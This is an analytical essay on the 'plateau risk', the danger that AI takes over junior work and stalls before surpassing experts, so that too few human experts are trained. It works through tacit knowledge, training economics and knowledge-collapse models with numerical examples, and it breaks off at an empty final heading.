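# The plateau risk: AI good enough to displace human experts but not to surpass them

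## What is the plateau scenario, and what would have to be true for it to happen?

In the plateau scenario, artificial intelligence (AI) takes over the work through which people become experts, then stops improving before it can do what experts do. The world would still need human experts but would train too few of them. This could happen in any occupation that people learn by doing its simpler tasks first, such as law or software engineering. Scientific research, including research on AI itself, matters most here.

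Suppose a biology laboratory used to take four doctoral students a year, who wrote the analysis code, ran the first statistics on new data and summarised earlier work. An AI system now does most of this in an afternoon, so the laboratory takes only two students, who spend their days directing the system. For years this seems to work, and the laboratory publishes more than before. After ten years, two of its senior people have retired. The AI still produces analyses that look right but are sometimes wrong, and the laboratory advertises for someone who can spot the errors. Few people apply, because other laboratories made the same choice in the same years.

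Researchers already describe parts of what happens in the imaginary laboratory. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026), on AI agents in social science, lists tasks that doctoral training has traditionally taught (running regressions, coding interview transcripts, writing literature reviews, answering reviewers) and claims that agents can now do all of them. To illustrate the judgement that could be lost, it uses difference-in-differences, a method that estimates a policy's effect by comparing how an affected and an unaffected group change over time. The method works only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the policy. A student who has worked through a difficult case by hand can see when AI-written code tests this assumption wrongly, unlike one who knows only how to run the software package. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) also links tasks to judgement. For instance, a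 junior researcher who delegates the planning of experiments may not learn what makes evidence decisive. Both papers argue from how these tasks used to teach people, and only experiments can settle how much people who work with AI fail to learn.

### Displacing and surpassing

AI displaces people, in the sense used here, when using it for a task is cheaper than employing a person, even if it doesn't match an expert. It surpasses experts when it does all of their work better than the best people do, including choosing which problems are worth the effort and judging whether a result is right.

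AI can reach the thresholds for displacing and surpassing experts many years apart, because the two involve different competitors. Displacement depends on whether AI is cheaper than a person at each task, and in a laboratory that person is often a beginner who makes mistakes and takes up a supervisor's time. Much of a beginner's value lies in the expert she will become, perhaps in another laboratory. To surpass experts, AI must do the whole job better than the strongest people in the field.

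Below the displacement threshold, laboratories keep hiring beginners, who learn by doing the work. Once AI surpasses experts, a shortage of human experts no longer holds the work back, though people might still want some to check what the AI does. Lovett (2026) sets the same upper limit in *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, a peer-reviewed article on professional training. Lovett assumes that AI still needs human oversight in work where errors matter. If AI became fully reliable on its own, Lovett writes, the problem would become one of displaced workers.

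The scenario therefore lies between the thresholds, where AI is good enough to replace people in junior posts but the senior posts still need people. A field might pass through that range quickly and suffer little, but a plateau would keep it there. A plateau is a period of years in which AI's ability at a kind of work stops rising, or rises too little to change who must do it, even if AI keeps improving at other things. More output could also make the remaining human work harder. An essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news outlet, predicts that AI will multiply low-quality science along with good science, so that telling them apart becomes a key challenge.

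### Tacit knowledge

This matters largely because people cannot become experts by reading. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the best-known account of why. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts from the observation that there are things "that we know but cannot tell". A cyclist, for example, keeps her balance without being able to explain how. Polanyi thought a textbook's list of symptoms was useless to a medical student who had not learnt to apply it at the bedside, and that a taxonomist needed many years of practice to become an expert at classifying new insects. In each case the expert relies on many small clues while focusing on the whole they form, and loses sight of the whole when focusing on the clues one by one.

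Teachers do teach such skills, but Polanyi argued that instruction always leaves a gap, which the pupil has to close by an intelligent effort of his own. A pupil who succeeds has discovered something the teacher was unable to tell him. If Polanyi is right, getting a correct answer from an AI does not close the gap, because the pupil learns through the effort.

Tacit knowledge is skill that nobody can fully write down and that people learn by practice, usually beside someone who has it. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) recounts the classic evidence for the importance of learning from such a person, Harry Collins's 1974 study of scientists trying to build a laser. Groups that had spent time with the builders of a working laser could build one, but groups that had only the published accounts could not. Ide (2025) argues in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*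 that because this knowledge is held by a person, the expert's time limits how fast it can spread. Ide cites a more recent study of a large firm that closed its offices and later called staff back. Younger engineers received more feedback when they sat near experienced colleagues, and afterwards wrote better code.

I would not lean on this evidence for more than it can bear.

Ide grants that people can also acquire tacit skill on their own by trial and error, but less efficiently, so they need a master partly to learn faster. Polanyi's account also does not rule out AI acquiring tacit skill, since AI learns from examples too.

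### The four conditions

For the scenario to happen, all of the following must hold:

1. AI displaces beginners.
2. The displaced beginners do not become experts by another route.
3. AI stalls before it surpasses experts.
4. The stall outlasts the training lag, which is the number of years between a beginner's entry and the time he or she can work as an expert.

If fields that adopt AI heavily take fewer doctoral students and junior staff than similar fields that don't, AI is the likely cause. If the numbers hold up, there is no displacement to explain, and if they fall just as fast where AI does little, the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in funding. Soundararajan, in *AI could mark the end of young people learning on the job*, says juniors used to do routine work in exchange for mentorship, and expects seniors to stop delegating that work once AI does it better. Headcounts can miss some of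 the damage. Lovett points out that juniors who keep their jobs may use AI to match the output of experienced colleagues without the struggle that once taught them, so training can get worse even when employment doesn't fall.

The plateau scenario requires that people have no other route to expertise, such as AI tutors, simulations or longer degrees. If people who learned in these ways can, several years later, catch a planted error unaided as often as people who trained the old way, the scenario fails. Lovett accepts that the danger shrinks wherever formal education can replace workplace experience, and cites a study in which doctors who worked actively with an AI system made more accurate diagnoses.

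Evidence of a stall would have to come from work that beginners do not do, such as choosing problems and judging findings. Years of flat results on those tasks despite rising spending would suggest that AI had stalled. An AI that took a research programme from first question to accepted conclusion as well as the best groups do would refute this. Forecasts disagree. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls it fairly likely that coming progress will produce models better at research than the smartest humans in nearly every important cognitive domain. *A Bear Case*, a forum essay from the time of GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7, expected no known method to reach human-level general AI. Neither forecast settles the question, and both predate the systems of late 2026.

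The condition about the training lag compares how long AI stalls with how long it takes to train experts, so it could fail if AI soon starts improving again or if training becomes faster. The lag also differs between fields. A five-year stall might outlast the training of a junior programmer but end well before a new doctoral student is ready to run a laboratory.

Some of these conditions also make others less likely. A visible stall in AI progress would give employers and students a reason to resume training, though this wouldn't recover the years already lost. And if beginners' tasks closely resemble experts' tasks, an AI that has mastered the beginners' work needs little further improvement to match the experts. The scenario fits best in a field where junior tasks teach people to do senior ones without being much like them.

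### What the training lag does to a steady field

A hypothetical example shows how the lag works. Suppose 100 beginners enter a field each year, all of them finish 8 years of training, and each works as an expert for 30 years. The field has 30 × 100 = 3,000 experts, with 100 arriving and 100 retiring each year. In year 0 AI cuts entry to 50 beginners a year, and in year 10 entry returns to 100.

| Years | New experts per year | Retirements per year | Number of experts |
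|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | 100 | 100 | 3,000 |
| 8 to 18 | 50 | 100 | falls from 3,000 to 2,500 |
| 18 to 38 | 100 | 100 | 2,500 |
| 38 to 48 | 100 | 50 | rises from 2,500 to 3,000 |

The number of experts stays the same for the first eight years, because the people who qualify in those years entered training before the cut. It then falls to five sixths of its old level by year 18, eight years after entry has recovered, and stays there until year 38, when the small cohorts begin to retire. The largest loss, as a share of the original number of experts, is the size of the cut times its length, divided by the length of a career: ½ × 10 ÷ 30, or one sixth.

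In a steady field, a short stall does little harm because the shortage of experts takes years to appear, though it then lasts a long time. If AI surpasses experts in year 5, no shortage ever appears, because the missing beginners would not yet have qualified. If it does so in year 10, the field is short 100 of its 3,000 experts. The full loss occurs only if the stall lasts 18 years or more.

The gap also moves to more senior experts over time. In year 18, it is among people who have been experts for less than ten years. By year 38, it is among those who have been experts for 20 to 30 years. Laboratories often choose their heads from this group, which is then half its usual size.

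The calculation leaves out late retirement and recruits from neighbouring fields, both of which would soften the shortage. It also assumes that the field stays the same size. A fast-growing field would be more exposed because most of its experts entered recently. Lovett reaches similar timing without a model. Assuming 5 to 20 years of development, Lovett estimates that if organisations cut entry-level posts from 2023, the shortage of experienced workers would appear between 2030 and 2045. Lovett presents the depletion of whole professions as a falsifiable prediction and says nobody has yet observed it.

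### Neighbouring worries

Deskilling is the loss of a skill that a person once had. Lovett cites a study of endoscopists, doctors who examine the gut with a camera, whose accuracy without AI fell after they adopted AI assistance. Practice might restore their skill, but someone who never acquired it must go through the whole training lag. Writers often treat losing a skill and never acquiring it as one problem, as *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) does when it warns of both atrophy and a generation that can operate the tools of science but not question them.

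Mass unemployment is also a separate matter. Losing fifty entrants a year would barely change a country's job figures, and those people might earn good livings elsewhere. AI that surpassed everyone could cause unemployment without a shortage of expertise. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) considers several of these futures for science: AI that replaces doctoral students, so that less expertise is passed on; more capable AI that also threatens senior posts; and regulated AI that supports researchers and increases scientific employment.

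In the plateau scenario, AI remains less capable than the best experts, and the trouble begins with a shortage of human experts. This differs from fears of losing control to superhuman AI, which assume a system more capable than the people who oversee it. The two risks overlap if the experts in short supply are those who check AI systems for safety.

### Where the worry comes from

The phrase "plateau risk" has no settled origin. In AI safety writing, "plateau" has had another meaning. *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, a 2023 forum post, uses it for the expectation that large language models will stall before AI transforms the world. Lovett traces the worry about training to Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that automation increases the need for human skill while reducing the chance to develop it. Narayanan and Kapoor made a related argument in *Could AI slow science?*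 A summary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum with a link to their essay, *How AI could slow scientific progress*, warned that overreliance on AI may cut short the learning that builds deep expertise. *The AI Expertise Paradox*, a February 2026 letter in Issues in Science and Technology by two researchers at Queen's University in Canada, argued that tools that let novices perform more like experts make them less likely to become experts.

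The fullest recent statement of the plateau scenario is *Borrowed expertise*, which Brookings published in July 2026. *Borrowed expertise* argues that today's gains from AI depend on people who developed their judgement before AI existed, by working through hard cases unaided and learning from their mistakes. A junior analyst's memo looks the same whether or not AI wrote most of it, so the firm cannot see when the analyst is learning less. Firms are also hiring fewer juniors, which will leave them short of senior staff in 15 years. If every firm in an industry does this, none can fill the gap by recruiting from the others. The author expects that by the 2040s senior staff will handle familiar tasks well and new ones badly.

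In response to the objection that AI could be an excellent tutor, the author agrees that it could in principle, but argues that students use the available systems to get answers, and that a product that withheld answers would lose its users to a competitor. The main support for this is the author's own teaching experience. The argument also depends on which products are chosen, which large buyers could change. The companion piece, *Repaying the inheritance* (2026), proposes that governments do so when they buy AI for schools and universities.

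Some of the essay's evidence doesn't fit its thesis well. In the customer service study it cites, novices and low-skilled workers improved by 34% with AI, while the most experienced hardly gained. The author answers that such work is mostly retrieving known answers, and points to consultants whose performance dropped by about 19 percentage points when they used AI on a task it could not solve. That result shows that AI can mislead its users, but not that deeper experts would have caught the error, which the argument requires. The customer service system had also learned tacit knowledge from the best agents and spread it to newcomers, so AI can evidently pass on some tacit knowledge.

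The essay compares AI with cheap computer hardware, which removed the pressure on most programmers to write efficient code. But it also says that this skill survived in fields that still needed it, such as graphics and scientific computing, which makes the precedent fairly reassuring. The companion piece's scenario of a time, 20 years from now, with "no one left to direct the tools" goes further than the arithmetic supports. In the illustrative field above, even if entry halved permanently, only a fifth of the experts would be lost by year 20. The claim that new experts will have weaker judgement is harder to dismiss, because it can't be tested by counting experts.

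The largest gap in the essay is that it gives no reason to expect AI progress to stall. The author describes what AI does badly in 2026, such as noticing that a field is asking the wrong question, and assumes it will still do these things badly in the 2040s. If AI surpassed experts in the 2030s, the retirement of today's experts would do far less harm than the author fears. The companion piece concedes that the threat is not certain, but argues for acting now because it would take few resources and waiting would take many more. The strength of this argument depends on how likely a long stall is, which neither piece estimates.

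## Why would employers stop training people they will later need?

An employer who trains a beginner pays for skills that the beginner can later take to another employer. The economist Gary Becker pointed out that this gives firms little reason to pay for general training, meaning training in skills that are just as useful at rival firms. If one bank spends years turning graduates into good analysts, another bank can then hire them away by offering slightly more money.

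Firms have trained beginners even though they may later leave. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, a post by the economist Luis Garicano, explains that juniors have in effect paid for their own training by doing useful routine work for low wages. A law firm can charge clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts. The fees cover her salary and give the firm an immediate return on the time it spends teaching her, so it loses less if she leaves after five years. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also treats apprentices' low wages as a form of tuition.

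Once AI can review contracts in minutes, clients no longer want to pay for the associate's hours, but she still needs teaching. The firm can respond by hiring only experienced people, as one technology company in Garicano's post did when it stopped recruiting software engineers below a level that usually takes three to seven years to reach. That company relies on other employers to train engineers for those years, but they have the same reason to stop. A firm can foresee a shortage of experts and still decide not to train any, because the people it trains may leave to work for its competitors.

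Becker's problem is milder in practice. Employers can profit from general training when workers can't easily change jobs, and in research a grant or a university often pays the doctoral student's stipend. But the supervisor still spends time teaching, and the student's work is part of what she gets in return.

### When does training stop paying?

Garicano and Luis Rayo, an economist at the Kellogg School of Management, modelled this bargain in *Relational knowledge transfers* (2017), before generative AI became an issue. In their model, an expert can teach a novice who has no money. The novice can leave at any time with whatever he has learnt, and stays only because there is more to learn. The expert therefore teaches slowly and keeps what the novice produces in the meantime. But a novice who learns slowly also produces little. The most profitable compromise is a "1/e rule", where e is the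 mathematical constant, about 2.718. The expert first teaches the novice, for free, just enough to produce 1/e (about 37%) of what a fully trained person produces. The novice then earns the rest of the knowledge by working.

A simplified sketch, not Garicano and Rayo's own proof, shows where e comes from. Let Y be the yearly output of a fully trained person, r the yearly interest rate and T the length of the training in years. After t years, the novice can produce y(t) a year, and could leave and earn that for good. If he stays, he earns nothing until year T and Y a year from then on. Discounted for the wait of T − t years, staying is worth the same to him as earning Y × e^(−r(T−t)) every year, starting immediately. The expert can let y(t) rise to this level but no higher, or the novice will leave. So the novice's output grows at the interest rate until it reaches Y.

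The expert keeps all of this output during training. Discounted back to the start, every year of it is worth the same, Y × e^(−rT), because output grows exactly as fast as the discount. The T years together are worth:

T × Y × e^(−rT)

Longer training gives the expert more years of output but makes each year worth less. The total value is largest when T = 1/r, and the novice then starts at an output of Y/e. At an interest rate of 10%, training lasts ten years.

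*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) adds AI to this bargain. AI creates an automation threshold, a level of knowledge below which a novice is no use because AI does the same work. It may also make experts more productive. The key quantity is the expertise leverage ratio, which the latest version of the paper defines as the output of a fully trained graduate divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. An earlier version, about "apprenticeships" rather than "careers", divided the graduate's output with AI by the output of AI alone. The two definitions agree if a novice just above the threshold produces barely more than AI does.

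A novice at the threshold produces Y/R, where R is the ratio. If R is above e, this is less than Y/e, the output at which training would have started anyway. AI then takes over only work that the expert would have taught the novice to outgrow on the first day, so the bargain is unaffected. If AI also raises Y, the expert earns more from the bargain than before. In this sense, Garicano and Rayo call careers "guaranteed viable" when R exceeds e.

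If R is below e, the expert has to give away more knowledge at the start to lift the novice over the threshold, and has less left to sell. In the sketch, training shrinks to ln(R)/r years, and its value to the expert becomes Y × ln(R) ÷ (R × r). Suppose the interest rate is 10% and a graduate produces 100 a year without AI and 120 with it:

| Output of a novice who just beats AI | Ratio | Novice's starting output | Length of training | Value of training to the expert |
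|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 37 | 10 years | 368 |
| 30 | 4 | 44 | 10 years | 441 |
| 60 | 2 | 60 | 6.9 years | 416 |
| 80 | 1.5 | 80 | 4.1 years | 324 |

At a ratio of 4, the expert gains from AI and trains people for as long as before. At 1.5, the training is worth less than it was without AI. If recruiting and onboarding a novice costs 350, an expert who used to take novices will now refuse. *AI and the Future of Talent* (Garicano, 2025), a set of slides for a conference talk, also says the supply of trained people is most likely to collapse when onboarding costs are high.

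In the row with a ratio of 2, training is still worth more than it was before AI, even though the ratio is below e, because graduates have become more productive. So nothing sudden happens at e. Training is safe when the ratio is above that threshold, but otherwise it depends on the numbers.

Shorter training is not necessarily a loss. Garicano and Rayo found in 2017 that apprenticeships under the 1/e rule are inefficiently long because the expert holds back knowledge to keep the novice. In the sketch, someone who trains for four years ends up knowing as much as someone who trains for ten. AI might therefore shorten the training lag, up to the point where experts stop taking novices at all.

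That reassurance depends on experts being able to hand over knowledge as fast as they like. In the last row of the table, the novice has to reach two thirds of a graduate's output before he is useful. If Polanyi was right about tacit knowledge, nobody can teach him enough to reach that level on the first day. He might need years of practice that produces nothing anyone wants to buy, and someone would have to pay for those years. *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (Kim, 2026) reports that Rayo would prefer universities to bring students up to the level at which they add more than AI does alone.

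Rayo describes the outcome as a race between a floor and a ceiling. AI raises the floor by doing beginners' work and raises the ceiling by making experts more productive. An AI that stalls just short of expert level and adds little to what experts can do leaves almost no gap between the floor and the ceiling.

### Fewer places with the best mentors

Garicano and Rayo model one expert and one novice, and the damage comes when the expert stops taking novices. Ide models a whole economy and finds that expertise can suffer even if every beginner still finds a job.

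In Ide's model, people live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Novices are all alike, but experts differ in skill, and a novice who works for an expert has that expert's skill in the next period, so every novice wants to work for the best experts. Novices have no savings and can't borrow against what they will learn, because a lender cannot repossess it, so the most they can do is offer to work for nothing. Ide models this limit by not letting wages fall below zero, and interprets it broadly enough to include the long hours that junior lawyers and doctors work for their pay. The best experts therefore have far more applicants than places. Ide notes that McKinsey accepts only 0.6% of its applicants, though firms also reject people for other reasons.

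Each expert runs one project, which consists of N routine tasks. Machines can do I of these tasks and novices do the other N − I. Since one novice does one unit of tasks, N − I is also the number of novices each expert hires. A machine has productivity m and a novice has the lower productivity h. An expert with skill q produces:

q × m^I × h^(N−I)

Ide assumes that each expert needs more than one novice. There are as many experts as novices, so the least skilled experts get no novices and their skill dies out, while better experts pass theirs on to several people. This is how the economy grows. In the long run, growth in each period is:

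1 + g = (N − I)^θ

Here g is the growth rate of output, and θ (theta), a number between 0 and 1, measures how far the best experts stand out from the rest (statistically, the thickness of the upper tail of the skill distribution). The best experts' skills spread faster when each expert has more novices.

For the paper's charts, Ide sets N = 2.7, I = 1, h = 1, m = 2 and θ = 0.5, with a discount factor that implies ten-year periods. Suppose AI improves so that I rises from 1 to 1.2. Ide does not calculate this case, and the arithmetic that follows only applies Ide's formulas to these numbers.

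Before the change, each expert has 1.7 novices and the economy grows by about 30% every ten years, since 1.7^0.5 is 1.30. Afterwards each expert has 1.5 novices and growth is about 22%. Output still jumps by about 22% at once, before anyone pays for the machines. Most of the jump comes from machines doing the newly automated tasks better than novices did (2^0.2, or 15%). The rest, about 6%, comes from experts who used to have no novices and can now hire some. After that, slower growth eats into the gain:

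| Periods after the change | Years | Output compared with no change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +22% |
| 1 | 10 | +15% |
| 2 | 20 | +8% |
| 3 | 30 | +1% |
| 4 | 40 | −5% |
| 10 | 100 | −35% |

No novice loses a job in this example, so a count of junior posts would show no change. The experts who already had novices now teach 88% of all novices, and the other 12% learn from people who would previously have taught nobody. In the next period those novices are weaker experts than they would have been, and some of them teach.

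The market doesn't correct this because novices have no way to pay experts to keep training them. When a top expert replaces a novice with a machine, the expert gains the extra output, but the novice loses access to a skill worth a great deal over a lifetime. Ide shows that the total loss can exceed the gain if people care enough about the future. With the numbers above and the paper's discount rate of about 4% a year, the switch to machines lowers the total value of present and future output by about 12%, again before machine costs. At discount rates much above 5%, the switch is worth making.

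The harm is also slow. In the example, an economy whose AI surpassed experts within 30 years would never fall behind. The result also depends heavily on θ. With θ = 0.2 instead of 0.5, output falls behind only in the tenth period, a century after the change. The model gives good reason to think that automating junior work could hold back expertise, but much weaker reason to think that the effect would be large within a few decades.

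Nobody has yet followed displaced juniors to see who trains them instead. Ide mentions press reports that graduates are joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. The closest systematic evidence comes from recessions and other shocks unrelated to technology. A study Ide cites found that economists who finish their doctorates in a weak job market start at lower-ranked institutions, with lasting effects on their research. That fits the idea that where people begin matters, though lower-ranked departments may also give their staff less time and money for research.

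### AI that creates more places

Both models allow for the opposite result. In Garicano and Rayo's model, AI can make graduates so productive that training them is more profitable than before. If the graduate in the last row of the earlier table produced 240 with AI instead of 120, the ratio would be 3, training would last ten years again, and that training would be worth 883 to the expert.

In an extension of Ide's model, AI can also free experts' time to run more projects and take on more novices. Suppose an expert supervises two projects with three trainees each, and AI takes over the work of one trainee on each project. If the AI needs no supervision and each trainee takes as much time as before, she has time for a third project and ends up with six trainees again. If the AI takes up some of her time, she ends up with fewer. She can have more than six only if the AI also makes the remaining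 trainees quicker to supervise, perhaps by catching their routine mistakes before she sees them. Likewise, in Ide's model, automation always reduces the number of trainees per expert when supervision time adds up across tasks. A sufficiently productive machine can increase that number only when saving time on one task also saves time on the others.

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so" automation for machines that are good enough to adopt but only slightly better than the workers they replace. Ide uses their idea to explain why mediocre AI makes the harmful case more likely. The expert saves hardly any time but still has one fewer trainee on each project. If the machines in the worked example were only 5% better than novices, instead of twice as good, the immediate rise in output would be about 7.5% rather than 22%. Growth would slow by the same amount, so output would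 fall behind by the second period instead of the fourth.

The two models differ on which kind of plateau does the most harm. In Ide's model, the worst AI is barely better than a beginner, because it frees little of the expert's time. In Garicano and Rayo's, training is least profitable when AI is nearly as good as the expert, because the novice then has little useful work to offer. This difference matters less once the time experts spend checking AI's work is included. If an AI wrote near-expert drafts that took an expert as long to check as a beginner's, it would be bad in both models, because it would replace the beginner without freeing the expert's time. How much AI harms training may depend more on how quickly experts can check its work than on how good the work is.

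New technology can also create junior work. The electronic spreadsheet took over clerks' arithmetic but gave junior analysts new tasks, such as cleaning data and checking complicated formulas. In Ide's model, technology that creates enough valuable junior work raises output immediately and also speeds up growth, because the best experts hire more novices. Ide thinks early payroll evidence suggests that generative AI has so far displaced more junior workers than it has created jobs for, but does not rule out that this could change.

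### Do beginners learn this way?

Both models assume that beginners learn by working with experts. Natalia Emanuel and her co-authors found support for this at a large firm, where engineers learned more when they sat near experienced colleagues. Ide reports that the researchers also found that other employers were more likely to poach these engineers for better jobs. This comes close to demonstrating Becker's problem directly, because the firm's senior staff had taught something useful and other companies got some of the benefit.

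The study offers less evidence on whether people learn from the routine work itself. The engineers learned from feedback on their code, and a firm could keep giving feedback after AI had taken over the simplest tasks. It could then automate much of the junior work without harming anyone's training, provided it still employed the juniors. The study can't show whether a firm would keep employing them, because the engineers' work was worth paying for throughout.

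Ide examines some of these doubts in extensions to the model. If some routine tasks teach nothing, automating them doesn't slow the spread of skill and may even speed it up. If experts teach each novice better when they have fewer of them, the drop from 1.7 to 1.5 novices per expert in the worked example would do less harm.

I find the rule about wages harder to accept. Many people borrow money to pay for training, though they usually pay universities rather than employers. Kim mentions that firms could train people in exchange for a promise to work for lower pay afterwards. Ide rules this out because such promises are difficult to enforce, and assumes that the available contracts stay the same however much automation changes the value of training. That assumption seems too pessimistic over 30 or 40 years. If places with good mentors became much scarcer and more valuable, trainees and employers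 would both have a strong reason to find a new way to pay for them.

### Giving up because AI is expected to win

Employers and students might also abandon training because they expect AI to surpass human experts. Someone who believes that AI will surpass surgeons in ten years has little reason to begin ten years of surgical training, and a hospital that believes the same has little reason to pay for it. If they are wrong, those surgeons will not have been trained.

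The sketch of Garicano and Rayo's model can show how strong this effect might be, although they do not use it this way. They find that apprenticeships last longer when people are more patient, and expecting your skills to become worthless has the same effect as impatience. Suppose the interest rate is again 10%, but everyone also thinks there is a 10% chance each year that AI will surpass experts and make their skills worthless. They then discount future income at about 20% a year, so the most profitable training lasts five years instead of ten, and its value to the expert falls from 368 to 184. If taking on a novice costs 200, experts stop training people, even though AI has not yet taken over any of their work.

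Employers who stop training people because they expect AI to surpass human experts will have been sensible if it does. If AI stalls instead, they may take years to notice, because it could stop improving at judging research findings while headlines about its progress in programming and mathematics kept people expecting it to overtake everyone. Higher pay for the remaining experts might not attract many beginners, who would have to believe that the high pay will last until they finish training. This reasoning rests on a theoretical model. Measuring the effect would require surveys that ask students and employers what they expect of AI and then track what they choose.

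Expectations about other people could also matter. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which workers learn from their tasks, and managers use AI both to automate old tasks and to create new ones. When workers can learn a lot on the job, the same economy can settle into either of two states. In one, workers learn quickly and become skilled managers, who create more tasks for the next workers to learn from. Cheaper AI helps here by making new tasks cheaper to create. In the other, firms automate most junior work, workers learn little, and cheaper AI pushes learning towards zero. In a related model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, the knowledge that people share can collapse.

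Workers are worse off in the state with little learning, but firms' profits are about the same in both states, so employers would see little sign of a problem in their accounts. No firm could fix it alone, because each is too small to change how much people learn across the economy. Afrouzi and colleagues point out that this problem differs from Becker's, since it would remain even if workers could pay for training by accepting lower wages.

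People can also make the opposite mistake and train for work that AI will soon take over. In *Training for Obsolescence?*, Peterson (2025) argues that schools and universities can see how AI helps them teach a skill today, but not how far it will later lower the wages for that skill, because no market puts a price on that future effect. They may then spend too much of their students' time on skills that AI makes easier to teach but will soon make less valuable. A country could train too few people for work that still needs experts while training too many for work that doesn't.

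## Could the loss of human expertise feed on itself?

Experts who work on hard cases produce knowledge that people outside their firm can use. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug may explain the fix online. If AI finds the bug instead, nobody writes the explanation, and the next programmer has less to learn from.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model what happens when this continues from one cohort to the next. In their worst case, people's shared knowledge disappears even though AI still gives excellent advice. An earlier paper, *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, used the phrase "knowledge collapse" for a different danger, that people would come to rely on AI systems whose answers cluster around the most common views.

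### One effort, two kinds of knowledge

The model separates general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from context-specific knowledge, such as the symptoms of one patient. Each kind is worth more to someone who also has the other. In the strictest version of the model, a decision succeeds only if the person gets both right.

In the model, people learn about the case at hand and add to shared knowledge through the same effort. A doctor who works through a difficult case helps her patient and adds a little to what all doctors know. But her addition to that shared knowledge is too small to affect her, so she works only as hard as her patient's case justifies. AI in the model gives advice about the individual case and adds nothing to shared knowledge.

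Acemoglu and colleagues measure knowledge as precision, which is one divided by the variance of the error in an estimate. In simplified notation, a person's precision about her own case is:

Y = p + a × e + τ

Here p is what she knows without trying, e is her effort, a is how much she learns from each unit of effort, and τ (tau) is the accuracy of the AI's advice. If X is the precision of general knowledge, her payoff is:

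P(X) × P(Y) − e^α / α

P is the chance that an estimate of a given precision falls close enough to the truth. The last term is what she loses by making an effort, and α, a number above 1, sets how steeply that loss rises as she works harder. She makes less effort when τ is high, because good advice leaves her little to gain from studying the case. She also makes less effort when X is low, because knowing her own case helps little without the general knowledge to interpret it.

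The common stock then changes from one cohort to the next:

1 / X(next) = 1 / (X + b × e) + d

The number b combines how much each person's effort teaches others with how many people share what they learn. The number d measures how fast the world changes. New diseases and software make old knowledge less useful, so X falls unless people keep learning.

### What tips a community into collapse?

In a steady state, people learn just enough to replace the knowledge that goes out of date. One such state always exists at zero, where nobody has enough general knowledge to make effort worthwhile. Whether a community can slide into it depends on the elasticity of effort, which is the percentage by which people cut their effort when its reward falls by 1%. In the model this equals 1/(α − 1), and the critical value is 4.

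To see why, suppose the stock is already small and then halves. The effort needed to maintain it falls to a quarter of what it was. If the elasticity is 2, people's actual effort falls only to half, which is more than enough, so the stock recovers. If the elasticity is 6, their effort falls to an eighth, which is too little, so the stock keeps shrinking.

When the elasticity is above 4 and AI is not too accurate, a community's knowledge can settle at either zero or a high level, depending on whether it starts below or above a threshold between them. More accurate AI lowers the high level and raises the threshold. Once the two meet, the high level no longer exists, and knowledge drifts to zero wherever it starts. A small improvement in AI can therefore cause a large loss of knowledge. Making the AI slightly worse again would not reverse the loss if knowledge had already dropped below the threshold.

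Sharing knowledge more widely makes collapse less likely, but with diminishing returns. In very large communities, the level of accuracy AI can reach without causing collapse grows only with the logarithm of the number of people sharing knowledge.

An elasticity above 4 is a demanding condition, because it means that a 10% fall in the reward for learning cuts effort by more than a third. Acemoglu and colleagues do not measure the elasticity, and they note that minimum years of training can keep doctors' effort from falling so sharply. A collapse seems more likely where people learn only as much as their immediate task requires.

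### Does better AI make things worse?

In the model, better AI can do harm even when effort is not elastic enough for a trap. The table below applies the model's equations to numbers that are not taken from Acemoglu and colleagues. It sets p and a to 1, b to 20, d to 0.1 and α to 2, so the elasticity is only 1. An accuracy of 1 means that AI's advice is as informative as what a person knows without trying. The percentages are the chances of being right once the community reaches its steady state.

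| Accuracy of AI's advice | General knowledge | Own case | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 73% | 70% |
| 1 | 94% | 85% | 80% |
| 2 | 89% | 92% | 82% |
| 3 | 83% | 96% | 79% |
| 6 | 60% | 99% | 60% |
| 10 | 33% | over 99% | 33% |
| 20 | 6% | over 99% | 6% |

Decisions are best when AI is moderately accurate. Beyond that point, people gain little from even better advice on their own cases and lose more from the decline in general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues prove more generally that, under a mild condition, welfare rises with accuracy up to some level, then falls, and approaches zero as the advice becomes perfect. If the elasticity is above 4, welfare drops to zero abruptly.

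This can still be consistent with the plateau scenario, in which AI does the most harm by stalling partway, and with Ide's argument that mediocre automation is the most damaging kind. Accuracy in this model means only how well AI answers individual cases, and an AI that answers them almost perfectly may still be unable to discover anything new. In the plateau scenario, such an AI has displaced beginners without surpassing the experts who renew the field's knowledge, so it belongs in the bottom rows of the table.

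An AI that surpassed experts would also produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues allow for this in an extension on "synthetic data", meaning data that AI generates without human learning. They add a constant amount, s, to the common stock in each period:

1 / X(next) = 1 / (X + b × e + s) + d

They show that knowledge then never falls to zero, although more accurate advice still lowers it. They do not work out the effect on welfare, but it can be calculated from the numbers behind the table. Suppose AI adds a quarter as much general knowledge per period as people did before AI existed. As its advice approaches perfection, the chance of a right decision then rises to 90% instead of falling towards zero. If AI added only a twentieth as much as people did, the chance would be 75%, which is still better than with no AI. In a field that changed faster, AI would need to add more knowledge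 to get the same results.

In this model, a plateau is therefore harmful if AI becomes very good at individual cases while adding almost nothing to general knowledge. A plateau at moderate accuracy would be close to ideal.

The harm also takes time to appear. If AI's accuracy jumped from 0 to 10 in the example, the first cohort would make the right decision 97% of the time, because it would inherit the knowledge built up before AI. Success would then decline, but it would stay above the old 70% until the ninth cohort, when it would fall to 68%. If AI started making its own discoveries before then, people would never be worse off than they were without it. The length of a cohort in years is not specified in the model.

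### What does the model leave out?

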